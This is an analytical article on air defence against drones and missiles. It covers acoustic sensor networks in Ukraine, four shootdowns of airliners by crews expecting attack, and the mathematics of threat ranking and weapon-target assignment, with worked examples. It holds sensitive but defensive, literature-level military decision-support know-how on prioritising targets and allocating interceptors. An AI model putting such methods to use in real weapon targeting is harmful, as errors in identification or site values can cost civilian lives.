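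The sensors cost $400 to $1,000 each, according to *Acoustic Sensor Systems for Artillery and Drone Threat Detection in Ukraine* (2026), a paper from NSATU, NATO's assistance and training command for Ukraine. At that price, 14,000 sensors cost less than four Patriot interceptors. The paper relies on press reports and AI tools, and some of its numbers are inconsistent. For example, it says full coverage requires about 12,500 sensors, which is fewer than it says Ukraine already has.

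The best-known performance figure comes from General James Hecker, then commander of US air forces in Europe. He said in 2024 that Ukraine had used the network to shoot down 80 of 84 drones in one attack, The Odessa Journal reports. Gun crews saw the drones' predicted routes on a tablet, and a gunner needed only six hours of training. But the figure measures the whole defence on one good night, not what share of the drones the microphones heard or how often they raised false alarms. Ukraine has published neither rate.

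Range seriously limits any single microphone. The manufacturer of FENEK, another Ukrainian acoustic system, gives ranges of 3 km against Shahed-type drones and 5 km against cruise missiles, according to Defence Blog's *Ukraine’s FENEK acoustic system now detects cruise missiles*. Sound takes about nine seconds to travel 3 km, so a microphone in the path of a Shahed at that distance would hear it about 50 seconds before it arrived. For a cruise missile 5 km away at 800 km/h, the sound would arrive only eight seconds before the missile. Useful warning therefore has to come from sensors much earlier on the route.

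A network also needs to check each sensor's detections against those of other sensors. The test results of Vilhurin and colleagues imply that their best model raised a false alarm on about 0.3% of the clips without a small drone. A microphone records 9,600 nine-second clips a day, so at that rate it would raise about 27 false alarms daily. If an alarm required detections from two neighbouring microphones in the same nine seconds, and their errors were independent, there would be about one false alarm every two weeks. In practice, the same gust of wind or passing vehicle may trigger both.

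It is also hard to tell from sound who owns a drone or whether it is armed. Zvook's recordings from tower microphones have one class for drones with electric or piston engines and another for jet aircraft, and a jet-powered drone does not clearly belong to either. Telling who owns a drone is a practical problem in Lithuania, and Kaszeta mentions reports that Ukrainian drones have strayed into the country's airspace because of Russian jamming. Such a drone may sound much like a Russian one.

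Lithuania began deploying a pilot version of Sky Fortress in October 2026. In Lrytas' *Lietuvoje diegiama ukrainietiška akustinė dronų aptikimo sistema „SkyFortress“* (2026), defence minister Robertas Kaunas described it as part of the surveillance stage of air defence, which comes before interception. A false alarm from a network that only gives warnings may needlessly send out a patrol or send people to shelters. If Lithuania let the same alarm fire a gun while civil aircraft were flying, the odds in the peacetime column of the table would apply.

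## How crews expecting attack have shot down airliners

Air-defence crews expecting an attack have shot down airliners several times. The four shootdowns described below killed 802 people between 1988 and 2024. In the first three, a person decided to fire; no inquiry has yet published how the fourth happened. Investigators have reconstructed some of these decisions to the second, so it is possible to ask which mistakes software would have avoided and which it would have repeated.

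### Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when an Iran Air Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that airlines shared with the Iranian air force. Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters there, and US intelligence had warned of an attack over the 4 July weekend. The year before, an Iraqi jet had attacked another American warship, USS Stark, killing 37 sailors. The Airbus left 27 minutes late, so it did not match the airline timetable on board the Vincennes.

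Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the inquiry. His report, *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air* (US Department of Defense, 1988), compares the crew's testimony with tapes from Aegis, the ship's air-defence system.

| Time (UTC) | Distance from ship | Height on the tapes | What the crew did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 87 km | just after take-off | An operator labels the aircraft "unknown, assumed enemy" |
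| 06:50 | 63 km | 1,900 m | An IFF operator reports a military code, and the crew relabels it an F-14 |
| 06:51 | 54 km | 2,100 m | The captain tells headquarters he will fire at 37 km unless it turns away; someone calls out that it may be an airliner |
| 06:52 | 37 km | 3,000 m | The captain holds fire |
| 06:53 | 30 km | 3,400 m | Late in this minute, a petty officer starts reporting that it is descending |
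| 06:54 | 19 km | 3,900 m | The captain fires two missiles |
| 06:54 | 15 km | 4,100 m | The missiles hit, and all 290 people on board die |

The tapes show that the airliner climbed the whole way at an ordinary speed, stayed inside its assigned airway and sent a civil transponder code. The captain, Will Rogers, decided to fire three minutes and 40 seconds after he first heard of a possible threat. He heard the first report that the plane was descending 20 to 30 seconds before that decision.

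The "F-14" label came from an IFF reply that probably belonged to another aircraft. The operator's IFF console accepted replies only from a selected area. When he selected the airliner near Bandar Abbas, he set that area over the airport, and it stayed there for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew on. Fogarty concluded that a military aircraft on the ground could have sent the reply, because the weather that day carried radio signals unusually far. Aegis never attached the military code to the airliner's track.

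The ship's crew broadcast repeated warnings on the military and civil distress frequencies, some addressed to an "Iranian F-14". Fogarty thought the airline pilots were probably too busy with the climb to monitor the civil distress channel, and he criticised the wording for not making clear which aircraft the crew meant. According to Snopes, the crew did not try the air traffic control frequencies, where an airliner was most likely to respond.

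### Scenario fulfilment

The crew's memories differed so much from the tapes that Fogarty asked for a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist. They suggested that the cause might be "scenario fulfilment", in which a person under stress who is already sure what is happening may unconsciously reject or misread information that does not fit. On this account, the stray IFF reply convinced the petty officer that an F-14 was attacking, and he reported the descent he expected from an attacker although his console showed a climb. He feared that his officers were too absorbed in the gunboats, so he repeated his reports whenever the command circuit was free, and was shouting by the end.

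The mistake reached the captain because nobody checked it. The senior air-warfare officer could have read the aircraft's altitude on his own console at a glance, but he passed on the report as fact. He testified that he had reacted to people he knew to be reliable. He also had to relay reports to headquarters by radio, which left him less time to check.

The evidence for scenario fulfilment is suggestive. The two specialists arrived after the hearings had closed, and Fogarty also offered simpler explanations. The petty officer may have called out the shrinking distance and listeners may have taken it for height, or he may have mixed up the two numbers on his display. Several of the crew remembered a height of about 2,400 metres. The aircraft did pass through that height, but only as it fell, 33 seconds after the missile hit, so some of the false memories may have formed after the shot. A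 1992 thesis listed in The Black Vault's *Shootdown Iran Air Flight 655 July 3 1988* considers both stress and the organisation of the crew as explanations.

Another American ship, USS Sides, tracked the same aircraft from about 33 km away. Its captain judged the aircraft no threat, partly because he thought an F-14 was poorly suited to attacking ships. Two of his crew recalled recognising it as a regular pilgrimage flight. But the Sides was not in the gunfight and the airliner was not heading for it, so its crew had less reason to be afraid.

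American crews had learned from experience to expect warplanes. In the month before the shootdown, they issued 150 radio challenges from their ships in the Gulf, only two of them to airliners. Yet at least 1,775 commercial flights passed through one regional control centre in a single week that July. The challenges therefore gave crews a poor idea of how many airliners there were.

### The display and the captain

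Before Fogarty's report came out, Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* described leaks that blamed the sailors and cleared Aegis. Fogarty found that Aegis had worked as designed. He added that the captain might not have fired if he had relied on its data alone.

But the design made the most useful data hard to see. The four large screens in front of the captain and his senior officers showed each aircraft's position, course and speed, but could not show its current height. To learn whether an aircraft was climbing, someone had to read a number on a small console display and compare it with an earlier one. Fogarty recommended considering whether to show height on the large screens, and also recommended an IFF setting that follows the selected aircraft. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wanted the screens to indicate "ascending" or "descending".

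Fogarty's superiors agreed that Rogers had acted reasonably on what he had been told, but they disagreed about how much the false report of a descent mattered. General George Crist, who commanded US forces in the region, thought it might have been pivotal. Crowe doubted that it was decisive, since an aircraft at that height could still have attacked. Crist censured the air-warfare officer, Crowe advised against it, and the defence secretary, Frank Carlucci, had it withdrawn. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reports that no one faced discipline.

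Critics of Rogers argue that he helped create the emergency that left him so little time. According to ADST's *USS Vincennes Shoots Down Iran Air Flight 655* (2014), from an American archive of diplomats' recollections, the Vincennes had pursued the gunboats into Iranian territorial waters. Fogarty, however, accepted that Rogers had been ready to break off until the boats turned towards him. The military's first account also damaged trust in it. Crowe had told the public that the aircraft was diving and was outside its air corridor, and the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* lists both claims among those that Fogarty's findings contradicted.

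### Malaysia Airlines MH17

On 17 July 2014, a Buk missile hit Malaysia Airlines MH17 about 10,000 metres above eastern Ukraine and killed all 298 people on board. Russian-backed separatists there were fighting Ukrainian forces and had shot down several military aircraft in the weeks before. An international criminal investigation traced the launcher to a Russian army brigade and found that it had fired from a field in separatist territory.

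Investigators have not publicly identified the crew that shot down Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 or the person who ordered the shot, and no recording from the launcher is public. The launcher was operating without the search radar and command vehicle of a full Buk battery, so the crew had a narrow view of the sky. Their radar could show an aircraft's height and speed, and their identification friend or foe (IFF) system could show that it was not a friendly military aircraft. Soon after the shot, separatist channels claimed that their side had shot down a Ukrainian transport plane. A Dutch court convicted three men of murder in 2022 for their part in obtaining and deploying the launcher, and thought the crew had probably mistaken the airliner for a military aircraft.

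Ukraine had closed the airspace only up to about 9,750 metres, and MH17 was flying some 300 metres above that limit. The Dutch Safety Board, which led the technical inquiry, concluded in 2015 that Ukraine had sufficient reason to close the airspace entirely. On the day of the shootdown, 160 airliners crossed the area.

### Ukraine International Airlines 752

Flight 752 took off from Tehran at 06:12 on 8 January 2020, about four hours after Iran had fired ballistic missiles at bases in Iraq housing American troops. Iran expected retaliation and had stationed short-range Tor missile launchers near the airport. The Government of Canada's *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* (2021) concludes that a launcher operator probably mistook the climbing airliner for an incoming cruise missile. According to Iran's timeline, he detected it at 06:13:56, tried to report it to his command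 at 06:14:19, fired 20 seconds later and fired again 30 seconds after that. All 176 people on board died.

After moving a mobile launcher, a crew has to realign the system with north. Iran's final report put this launcher's alignment error at 105 degrees; an earlier Iranian report had given 107, according to DW. Such an error shifts the direction of every track but leaves its distance, height and speed correct. The airliner came from the airport, south-east of the launcher, but appeared to come from the south-west, the direction of Iraq.

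Iranian procedure required the operator to get approval before firing. Iran says that his message never reached the coordination centre and that he fired without an answer. The Canadian team could not confirm that he had sent a message. It found no evidence of jamming, but thought it plausible that the network or the command post was overloaded. It also asked why nobody had noticed the misalignment earlier. Four airliners had left the airport after the time Iran gives for the launcher's move, and the operator should have needed his command's help to identify each of them.

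Each government had reasons to favor its own account. Iran had the launcher, the crew and the crash site, and in its report blamed the military errors on one operator. Canada had lost 55 citizens and relied partly on classified intelligence that outsiders cannot check. Canada accepted that the operator had probably fired without approval, but held his commanders responsible for putting launchers on high alert beside a working airport.

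Iran had rated the risk to flights leaving Tehran as "low" and kept the airspace open. Its only safeguard was requiring military approval for each departure. Flight 752 received its clearance at 05:55, about 20 minutes before the shot. *Command and Control Failures*, a later part of the Canadian report, says Iran gave no evidence that its military had passed the flight's details to the launcher. The US aviation regulator had banned American airlines from Tehran's airspace at 03:40 because of the danger of misidentification, but its notice did not go to Ukraine.

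### Azerbaijan Airlines 8243

On 25 December 2024, an Azerbaijan Airlines Embraer with 67 people on board was approaching Grozny, in southern Russia, while Russian forces were defending the area against Ukrainian drones. Something struck it twice at 05:13 UTC as it was about to land, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Kazakh investigation into Aktau plane crash concludes external objects caused disaster* (2025). The pilots flew the damaged aircraft across the Caspian Sea, but it crashed near Aktau, Kazakhstan, killing 38 people. The other 29 survived.

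Russia first suggested that a bird strike had caused the Azerbaijan Airlines crash, according to Global Voices' *‘Foreign metal objects’ led to the crash of Azerbaijan Airlines flight* (2025). Kazakhstan's investigators found holes made by metal fragments. In December 2025, they concluded that parts of a warhead had presumably caused the damage, but they could not establish the warhead's origin, according to OC Media's *Kazakhstan’s interim report finds ‘warhead elements’ caused Azerbaijan Airlines crash*. The Azerbaijani news agency Report.az, in *Interim report says AZAL plane was shot down over Grozny*, attributes the shot to a Russian Pantsir-S, a short-range system with guns and missiles, and says that Russian jamming had disabled the aircraft's communications.

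Russia's position later changed. In October 2025, President Putin told Azerbaijan's president, Ilham Aliyev, that two Russian missiles had exploded about ten metres from the aircraft, and he cited Ukrainian drones and technical faults in the air-defence system. On 15 April 2026, the two foreign ministries announced a settlement that included compensation (Петрова, 2026, *Россия и Азербайджан договорились о компенсациях за крушение самолета AZAL*). Daryo's *Full Video of AZAL Plane Crash Released* says that a 2026 statement blamed an "unintentional action" by the Russian defence system, and Вести.UZ's *Москва и Баку закрыли тему крушения самолёта AZAL* (2026) says the system was triggered accidentally.

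These phrases could describe a faulty launcher, an automatic mode that selected the wrong track, or a crew that mistook the airliner for a drone. Russia has not said what the operators saw or who authorised the shot.

### Would an automatic mode have fired?

An automatic mode would have had the same sensor data as the crew, so whether it would have fired at these airliners depends mostly on its rule for when to fire.

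| Flight | It would have fired if | It would have held fire if |
|---|---|---|
| Iran Air 655 | The rule covered any unidentified aircraft that came from an Iranian airfield, headed for the ship and ignored warnings | The rule required a descent, or a civil code inside an airway blocked the shot |
| MH17 | Any aircraft without a friendly IFF reply counted as hostile | The launcher could read civil transponders, or the rule excluded aircraft at airliner height and speed |
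| Flight 752 | The rule covered anything that seemed to approach from Iraq | The rule excluded climbing aircraft, or the launcher could not fire without approval from command |
| Flight 8243 | The rule covered everything near Grozny during the drone attack | The launcher received the airport's traffic data, or the rule excluded aircraft on the landing path |

Fogarty's remark about relying on the system's data suggests that a machine might have held fire on Iran Air 655, because the tapes show a steady climb and no military code. Crowe, however, argued that even without the F-14 label, the aircraft would have remained "unidentified, assumed hostile", and the captain would have had to treat it the same way. Software that followed the rule as Crowe understood it would have fired. If the crew had set it to fire at 37 km, the distance Rogers first announced, it would have fired about a minute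 and a half before he did. Rogers used that time to wait for better evidence.

The ship had one weapon in an automatic mode, a Phalanx gun set to engage aircraft but under a "hold fire" order. Its second Phalanx was not working. The airliner never came within the automatic gun's range.

Automation would probably have made little difference in the MH17 shootdown without better information. Software on a lone launcher that could recognise only friendly military aircraft would have had no more information than the crew.

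In an automatic mode, the misaligned launcher that shot down Flight 752 could have shot down more airliners than its operator did. Other airliners had left on similar paths that morning, and he had let them pass. Software that treated their apparent direction as proof of an attack might have fired at them one after another. But the misalignment did not affect the height readings, so a rule that excluded climbing aircraft could have saved all of them.

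Software could also have prevented that shot by keeping the launcher locked until a human at command sent approval. Iran already required that approval, but one man could fire the launcher without it. In a real attack, the lock would also have kept the launcher from firing whenever the network failed, which is one reason armed forces hesitate to install one.

The answer for Flight 8243 is the most speculative. An airliner on approach is larger and usually faster than a propeller-driven drone, so a well-designed classifier should tell the two apart. But if the Pantsir was already in an automatic mode, its software failed to distinguish them.

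Automation could remove some of the failures in these cases, such as crew members misreading a climb as a descent out of fear or being persuaded by shouting. It would not remove failures with causes other than the crew's judgment. A launcher with its north set wrong would give a program the same wrong directions it gives a crew. Software also cannot close an airport, and it would apply a bad definition of "hostile" to every aircraft that fits it.

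Four accidents are too few to establish whether people or machines are safer overall. Nobody has compiled a comparable record of the airliners that crews examined as possible threats and left alone, as the crew of the Sides did. An automatic mode that would have held fire on all four airliners that were shot down might still have fired on some that crews left alone.

### What changed afterwards

After 1988, Carlucci promised changes to the Aegis displays, as well as psychological testing for their operators. Fogarty proposed that radio warnings state the aircraft's transponder code and position, so that pilots could tell they were being addressed. Crist rejected that wording because he considered the Navy's existing revision adequate. Fogarty also suggested that airliners cross the Gulf above 25,000 feet (7,600 metres) for their protection, but MH17 was well above that height when the Buk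 missile hit it.

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets aviation standards, issued guidance on military activity that could endanger civil aircraft after Iran Air 655 was shot down. After MH17, the Dutch investigators recommended sound risk assessments, early closure of dangerous airspace and specific warnings to airlines. ICAO's 2018 guidance defines a conflict zone to include airspace where armed forces are on heightened alert, even if fighting has not begun. Tehran's airspace met that definition on the morning Flight 752 was shot down, and the Government of Canada says Iran had the guidance. After the shootdown, Canada launched the Safer Skies Initiative to promote better protection for flights near conflicts, and permanently funded its own office for conflict-zone warnings.

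The guidance leaves the decision to close airspace to the state that controls it. That state knows most about its own missile launchers, but closure costs it money and can reveal that it expects an attack. Iran would have given the United States a hint if it had stopped flights over Tehran before firing at the bases in Iraq. It had less reason to allow flights once the missiles had landed and its launchers were on alert.

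Governments have since followed the guidance unevenly. In May 2025, India accused Pakistan of keeping its airspace open to airliners during a drone attack on India. In June 2025, Israel, Iran, Iraq and Jordan closed their airspace when Israel attacked Iran, and Qatar closed its airspace before Iranian missiles arrived at an American base there. Several Gulf states closed theirs when the 2026 war with Iran began. Few countries could sustain a closure as long as Ukraine's, especially those with international hub airports.

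Russia usually closes individual airports when drones approach and reopens them when the danger passes. This keeps most flights running, but it depends on early detection and quick communication between the military and air traffic control. If either is late, an airliner may already be on its final approach when the launchers start firing, as Flight 8243 was. Kazakhstan's final report on that flight is supposed to recommend ways to prevent another shootdown. In May 2026, more than a year after the crash, Caucasian Knot's *Kazakhstan's Ministry of Transport has not closed its investigation* (2026) reported that the investigators were still working.

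## Ranking threats and assigning weapons

Once a crew has decided which tracks are hostile, it has to choose which to shoot at first and with what. An experienced officer can do this unaided for three tracks. With fifty tracks and several kinds of weapon, there are too many possible plans for anyone to compare, and a poor plan lets through drones and missiles that the same interceptors could have stopped. Software therefore ranks the tracks (threat evaluation) and proposes the shots (weapon assignment).

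### Ranking the tracks

Roux and van Vuuren (2007), in *Threat evaluation and weapon assignment decision support*, divide a threat into capability (the harm an aircraft could do) and intent (whether its crew means to do it). They consider intent harder to assess because it depends on what somebody is thinking. Intent is easier to assess when a track is correctly identified as a one-way attack drone, because someone has sent it to hit something. The defence still has to estimate where it is going and whether it is armed.

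Most ranking methods use some of these measures:

- Time to impact is the distance to a defended place divided by the track's speed. A more cautious version, which Roux and van Vuuren (2008), in *Real-time threat evaluation in a ground based air defence environment*, describe, assumes that the aircraft will turn towards the place as sharply as it can and then fly straight at it.
- Closest approach is how near the track will pass to the place if it holds its course. This can mislead, because a drone that seems set to pass 20 km away may turn at its next waypoint.
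- The likely target matters because some places are worth more than others.
- The type of weapon matters because a cruise missile carries several times as much explosive as a Shahed.
- Confidence is how sure the defence is about the track's identity and position.

Software can combine these measures through rules, weighted scores or probabilities. A 2008 design by Roux and van Vuuren uses all three. Simple rules flag an aircraft that enters a forbidden zone or suddenly changes speed. Scores between 0 and 1 then rank the aircraft. A probability model estimates the chance that each aircraft will attack each place. This model requires detailed knowledge of the enemy's weapons and tactics, so the design uses it only when enough data are available. *A Bayesian network approach to threat evaluation* (Johansson and Falkman, 2008) describes a system built from linked probabilities so that it can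 handle imperfect observations.

Here is an illustrative weighted score for three tracks:

score = *c* × (0.3*u* + 0.2*a* + 0.3*v* + 0.2*w*)

Urgency *u* rises from 0 at ten minutes before impact to 1 at impact. The course factor *a* falls from 1 for a track heading straight for the target to 0 for one that will pass 5 km from it. The value of the likely target is *v*, the size of the warhead is *w*, and *c* is the crew's confidence that the track is an armed attacker.

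| | Cruise missile | Attack drone | Possible decoy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance and speed | 40 km at 800 km/h | 6 km at 180 km/h | 3 km at 180 km/h |
| Time to impact | 180 s | 120 s | 60 s |
| Urgency *u* | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Course *a* | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Likely target and its value *v* | power station, 1.0 | fuel depot, 0.5 | hospital, 0.9 |
| Warhead *w* | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Confidence *c* | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
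| Score | 0.82 | 0.55 | 0.32 |

Ranking by time to impact alone would reverse the order. The ranking also depends heavily on identification. If a camera image raised the crew's confidence that the third track is armed from 0.4 to 0.7, the track's score would rise to 0.56 and it would rank above the attack drone.

Because a weighted score adds its factors, a track that certainly has no warhead can still score high for being close and on course. Multiplying the chance that a track is armed by the chance that it arrives and the damage it would do avoids this, but requires actual probabilities rather than rough scores from 0 to 1. *Critical Infrastructure Defense Against Aerial Swarms Under Sensing Uncertainty* (2026) multiplies a weighted sum by a confidence factor that measures how reliable the tracking data are. A drone that radar detects only now and then, perhaps because it is flying very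 low, would therefore rank lower, although it may be just as dangerous as the others.

The weights are judgements. In a simulated raid on an airfield, *A method of Risk Analysis and threat management using analytic hierarchy process* (2026) ranks a distant Su-27 fighter below a cargo aircraft that is very close and intends to attack. Most officers would probably agree with that ranking, but they might agree less about how far away the fighter has to be for the cargo aircraft to rank higher.

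### The assignment problem

A ranking does not settle who shoots at what. The most dangerous track may be out of reach of every weapon but one, and that weapon may also be the only one that can stop the second most dangerous. Manne (1958), in *A Target-Assignment Problem*, put the choice into mathematical form and noted its resemblance to the problem of assigning people to jobs. In today's notation, the task is to choose whole numbers *x*ᵢⱼ that

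minimise Σᵢ *V*ᵢ × Πⱼ (1 − *p*ᵢⱼ)^*x*ᵢⱼ

Here *V*ᵢ is the value to the defence of destroying target *i*, *p*ᵢⱼ is the probability that one shot from weapon *j* kills that target, and *x*ᵢⱼ is the number of shots that weapon *j* fires at it. No weapon can fire more shots than it has. The product is the chance that the target survives every shot, so the sum is the expected total value of the surviving targets. A target has a 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% chance of surviving two shots that each have a kill probability of 0.8. The first shot removes 80% of the danger and the second removes only another 16%. This diminishing return makes the problem harder than assigning people to jobs.

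Suppose target A is worth 10 and target B is worth 8. Weapon 1 has a kill probability of 0.9 against A and 0.8 against B. Weapon 2 has 0.8 against A and 0.2 against B. Each weapon has one shot.

| Plan | Expected value left standing |
|---|---|
| Weapon 1 at A, weapon 2 at B | 10 × 0.1 + 8 × 0.8 = 7.4 |
| Weapon 1 at B, weapon 2 at A | 10 × 0.2 + 8 × 0.2 = 3.6 |
| Both at A | 10 × 0.1 × 0.2 + 8 = 8.2 |
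| Both at B | 10 + 8 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 11.3 |

The best single shot is weapon 1 at A, which removes 9 points of expected value. A program that takes this shot first has only weapon 2 left for B, and 7.4 points remain. The best plan fires weapon 1 at B, because no other weapon works well there, and weapon 2 at A, where it is only slightly less effective than weapon 1. This leaves 3.6 points.

If each weapon fires once, two weapons and two targets allow four plans, while twenty weapons and fifty targets allow 50²⁰, or about 10³⁴. Lloyd and Witsenhausen proved in 1986 that the problem is NP-complete, according to *Exact and Heuristic Methods for the Weapon Target Assignment Problem* (Ahuja, Kumar and colleagues, 2003). Their result applies to the yes-or-no question of whether any plan leaves less than a given value standing. A computer can check a proposed plan quickly, but every known method that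 answers the question in all cases has a worst-case running time that grows faster than any fixed power of the number of weapons and targets.

NP-completeness describes how the time needed to solve the hardest cases grows with their size, and a battery's fifty targets may not be a hard case. *Algorithm Suite for SDI MidCourse Weapons Allocation* (1987), written for a planned American defence against ballistic missiles, cited NP-completeness as its reason for using approximate methods. In 2003, Ahuja and colleagues wrote that no existing exact method could solve even 20 weapons against 20 targets. Their own methods found the best plan for up to 80 against 80, and near-best plans for 200 against 200 within a few seconds. Bertsimas and Paskov, in *Solving Large-Scale Weapon Target Assignment Problems in Seconds Using Branch-Price-And-Cut* (2025), handle up to 10,000 weapons and targets on a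 laptop, and find exact solutions in seconds to some problems that used to take hours.

Some versions of the assignment problem are easy to solve at any size. If all the weapons are identical, taking the best remaining shot each time produces the best plan, so a defence with one kind of interceptor at one site may need only a sorted list. *Probabilistic Weapon-Target Allocation Models for the Critical Infrastructure Protection* (Norkin, 2026) shows that the problem also becomes linear if every target gets exactly one shot.

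Norkin also adds conditions that matter to a defender of power stations and similar sites, including a minimum kill probability for chosen targets. A defender who wants a 99% chance of destroying a particular missile needs three shots if each has a kill probability of 0.8, but 17 if each has a kill probability of 0.25. Another version adds the cost of the interceptors to the expected damage, so the software stops firing when another shot would cost more than the damage it is expected to prevent.

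### Shooting, looking and shooting again

Manne's version of the problem assumes that every weapon fires at once. If there is time, a crew can use fewer missiles by firing, checking the result and firing again only at targets still flying. Two missiles fired together, each with a kill probability of 0.8, have a 96% chance of destroying a drone. Firing the second only if the first misses gives the same chance but uses 1.2 missiles on average. Against 30 drones, this takes about 36 missiles instead of 60.

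The saving depends on having time for a second shot. In the earlier missile example, there was time for one only if nobody had to approve each shot separately. Requiring separate approval can therefore use up interceptors as well as time, because a crew that expects only one chance to fire has to launch two interceptors at once.

In *The Dynamic Weapon-Target Assignment Problem*, from around 1989, Hosein and Athans calculated how much it helps to see the results of earlier shots before firing again when the aim is to save places on the ground. In one example, ten equally valuable places each face ten missiles, and any missile that gets through destroys its target. The defence has 200 interceptors, each with a kill probability of 0.6. If it must fire them all at once, the best plan is to use 40 interceptors at each of five places and abandon the other five, which saves 3.9 places on average.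 Spreading the interceptors evenly would save only about 1.7, because most places would take at least one hit.

With two rounds, the defence can fire one interceptor at each of the 100 missiles, see which 40 or so survive, and use the remaining 100 interceptors on those. It then saves at least 7.1 places on average and abandons none at the start. Having time to check the results of the first round can therefore reduce the number of places a defence has to give up in advance.

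*Meeting Uncertain Threats with Feedback* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studies longer engagements, in which the defence fires a fixed number of interceptors each round and learns the result before the next. When all the attackers are equally hard to hit, the best policy is to spread the shots evenly over the survivors. When they differ, even spreading still does well if the number of shots per round keeps pace with the size of the raid, needing at most a fixed number of extra rounds to destroy every attacker, however large the raid. This makes even spreading useful for a crew that does not know its kill probabilities well. With two attackers and a distant deadline, however, it is best to concentrate the first round on the harder one, which will probably need more attempts.

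This model requires the defence to fire its full allowance every round, so it cannot show when to save interceptors for a second wave, but a simple calculation can. Suppose ten drones are approaching and the crew has 20 interceptors, each with a kill probability of 0.8, and no time to check the result between shots. Firing one interceptor per drone lets two drones through on average, and firing two per drone lets through 0.4. The second ten interceptors therefore stop 1.6 more drones on average, whereas they would stop eight if the crew saved them for a second wave of ten.

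If both waves would do the same damage, holding back is better when the chance of a second wave is above 20%. If the second wave would bring missiles that do five times as much damage, the threshold falls to 4%. Either way, the crew has to estimate from intelligence or experience what the enemy will do later that night, because radar cannot show this.

### Comparing the methods

| Method | How it works | Main weakness |
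|---|---|---|
| Exact | Rules out whole groups of plans that cannot beat the best one found so far | An awkward case can take much longer than a typical one |
| Greedy | Takes the shot that removes the most expected damage, then the next best | Can use up a versatile weapon too early, as in the two-by-two case |
| Heuristic | Starts from a reasonable plan and swaps weapons between targets as long as this helps | Can stop at a plan that no small swap improves |
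| Learned | Practises on simulated raids and adjusts its choices to reduce damage | May do badly in a raid unlike those it practised on |

Greedy methods remain popular because they are fast and easy to divide among several units. *Distributed Marginal Return* (2026) uses a greedy method that lets separate units agree on assignments with little communication. Chen and colleagues found in numerical tests that greedy rules designed for a particular goal, such as destroying every attacker before a deadline, came close to the best possible result. *Generalized Intelligence for Tactical Decision-Making* (2025) instead uses a large language model to reassign interceptors during an engagement.

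Palmas (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Decision-Level Interception Prioritization in Drone Swarm Defense*, tests a learned method in a simulation where 50 drones attack three zones worth 2, 5 and 10 points. Four weapons defend the zones, and each needs time to turn and half a second to recharge. After training the program for 80 million simulated steps, Palmas compared it with a handwritten rule over 500 raids. The rule ranked drones by their explosive power and their distance from the zones, giving more weight to larger and more valuable zones. The drones caused 52.1% of the possible damage when the defence used the rule and 40.7% when it used the learned program.

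The comparison shows that learning can beat one simple rule, but that rule scored the drones without considering where the weapons were pointing, while the learned program had access to the weapons' angles. The program's weapons spent 67% of the time locked on a target, compared with 53% for the rule's, so some of its advantage may have come from turning them less. A better rule might have narrowed the gap, and Palmas did not compare the program with an exact method.

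The simulated area was also only 200 metres across, and the drones were all hostile and followed fixed paths. The software received noisy position data and often misestimated warhead size, but it never had to distinguish a drone from an airliner or a decoy.

The results for exact and greedy methods also come from computation and simulation, and they depend on assumptions. The standard formula treats the values and kill probabilities as known and every shot as independent. If two missiles rely on the same radar and it is jammed, both will probably miss, so the 4% chance of survival calculated earlier could in practice be close to 20%.

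Errors in the kill probabilities can matter more than the choice of method. In the two-by-two case, suppose weapon 2 really has a kill probability of 0.2 against A instead of 0.8. The supposedly best plan then leaves 10 × 0.8 + 8 × 0.2 = 9.6 standing, which is worse than the greedy plan's 7.4. The greedy plan is better whenever the true probability is below 0.42. Published success rates for Ukraine's interceptor drones differ widely, so a large error is realistic. If a defence already has a reasonable program, recording the results of its shots could help more than a faster algorithm.

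### Who decides what to leave exposed

The software also needs values for the places it defends, and people usually set these before the attack. In the design by Roux and van Vuuren, planners give each defended place a priority based on its importance to the mission, how easy it is to repair and how vulnerable it is. The program multiplies the threat an aircraft poses to each place by that place's priority and adds up the results. The priorities have to sum to one, so raising one place's priority lowers those of the others.

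Small differences between these values can decide which place gets no protection. Suppose a hospital is worth 10, a power station 9 and an air base 8. Four drones attack each place, and one hit destroys it. The defence has 12 interceptors, each with a kill probability of 0.8, and must fire them all at once. The plan that saves the most expected value assigns eight interceptors to the hospital, four to the power station and none to the air base. The hospital then has an 85% chance of surviving and the power station 41%.

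If a planner raises the base's value from 8 to 9.5, the four interceptors move from the power station to the base. The power station's chance of survival falls from 41% to zero, though nobody has changed its value or ordered it abandoned. An equal split would give all three places a 41% chance. Some governments might prefer that as fairer, even though it saves less expected value. They would have to build that preference into the software, because the formula only adds up expected losses.

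If officials set the value of each defended site in advance, they can consult hospital managers and power engineers and record who approved the values. A lieutenant then doesn't have to choose between a hospital and a power station during an attack. But importance to the mission is a military measure, and a hospital may rank low on it. If the software also counts the cost of interceptors, someone has to express the hospital's value and the interceptors' cost in the same units.

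The values assigned to defended sites also go out of date. A hospital may have moved its patients, or an earlier raid may have destroyed the transformer that made a power station important. An automatic system would keep defending the site at its old priority until someone changed the value. Setting these values may matter more to people on the ground than approving any single shot, whether or not the law counts assignment software as part of an autonomous weapon.

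### Checking a plan for fifty targets

An operator who checks fifty proposed shots one at a time, at five seconds each, needs 250 seconds. The jet drone in the earlier example crosses the engagement window in 200 seconds, so the operator cannot check them all in time.

An operator who checks each shot separately can also miss a bad plan. In the two-by-two case, the worse plan looks sensible because it sends the better weapon at the more valuable target. An operator who mistook the best plan for an error and switched to the worse one would double the expected loss. The same switch would be right if the operator knew that weapon 2 had been missing targets like A all week. An experienced person can therefore help, but mostly by questioning the numbers behind the plan.

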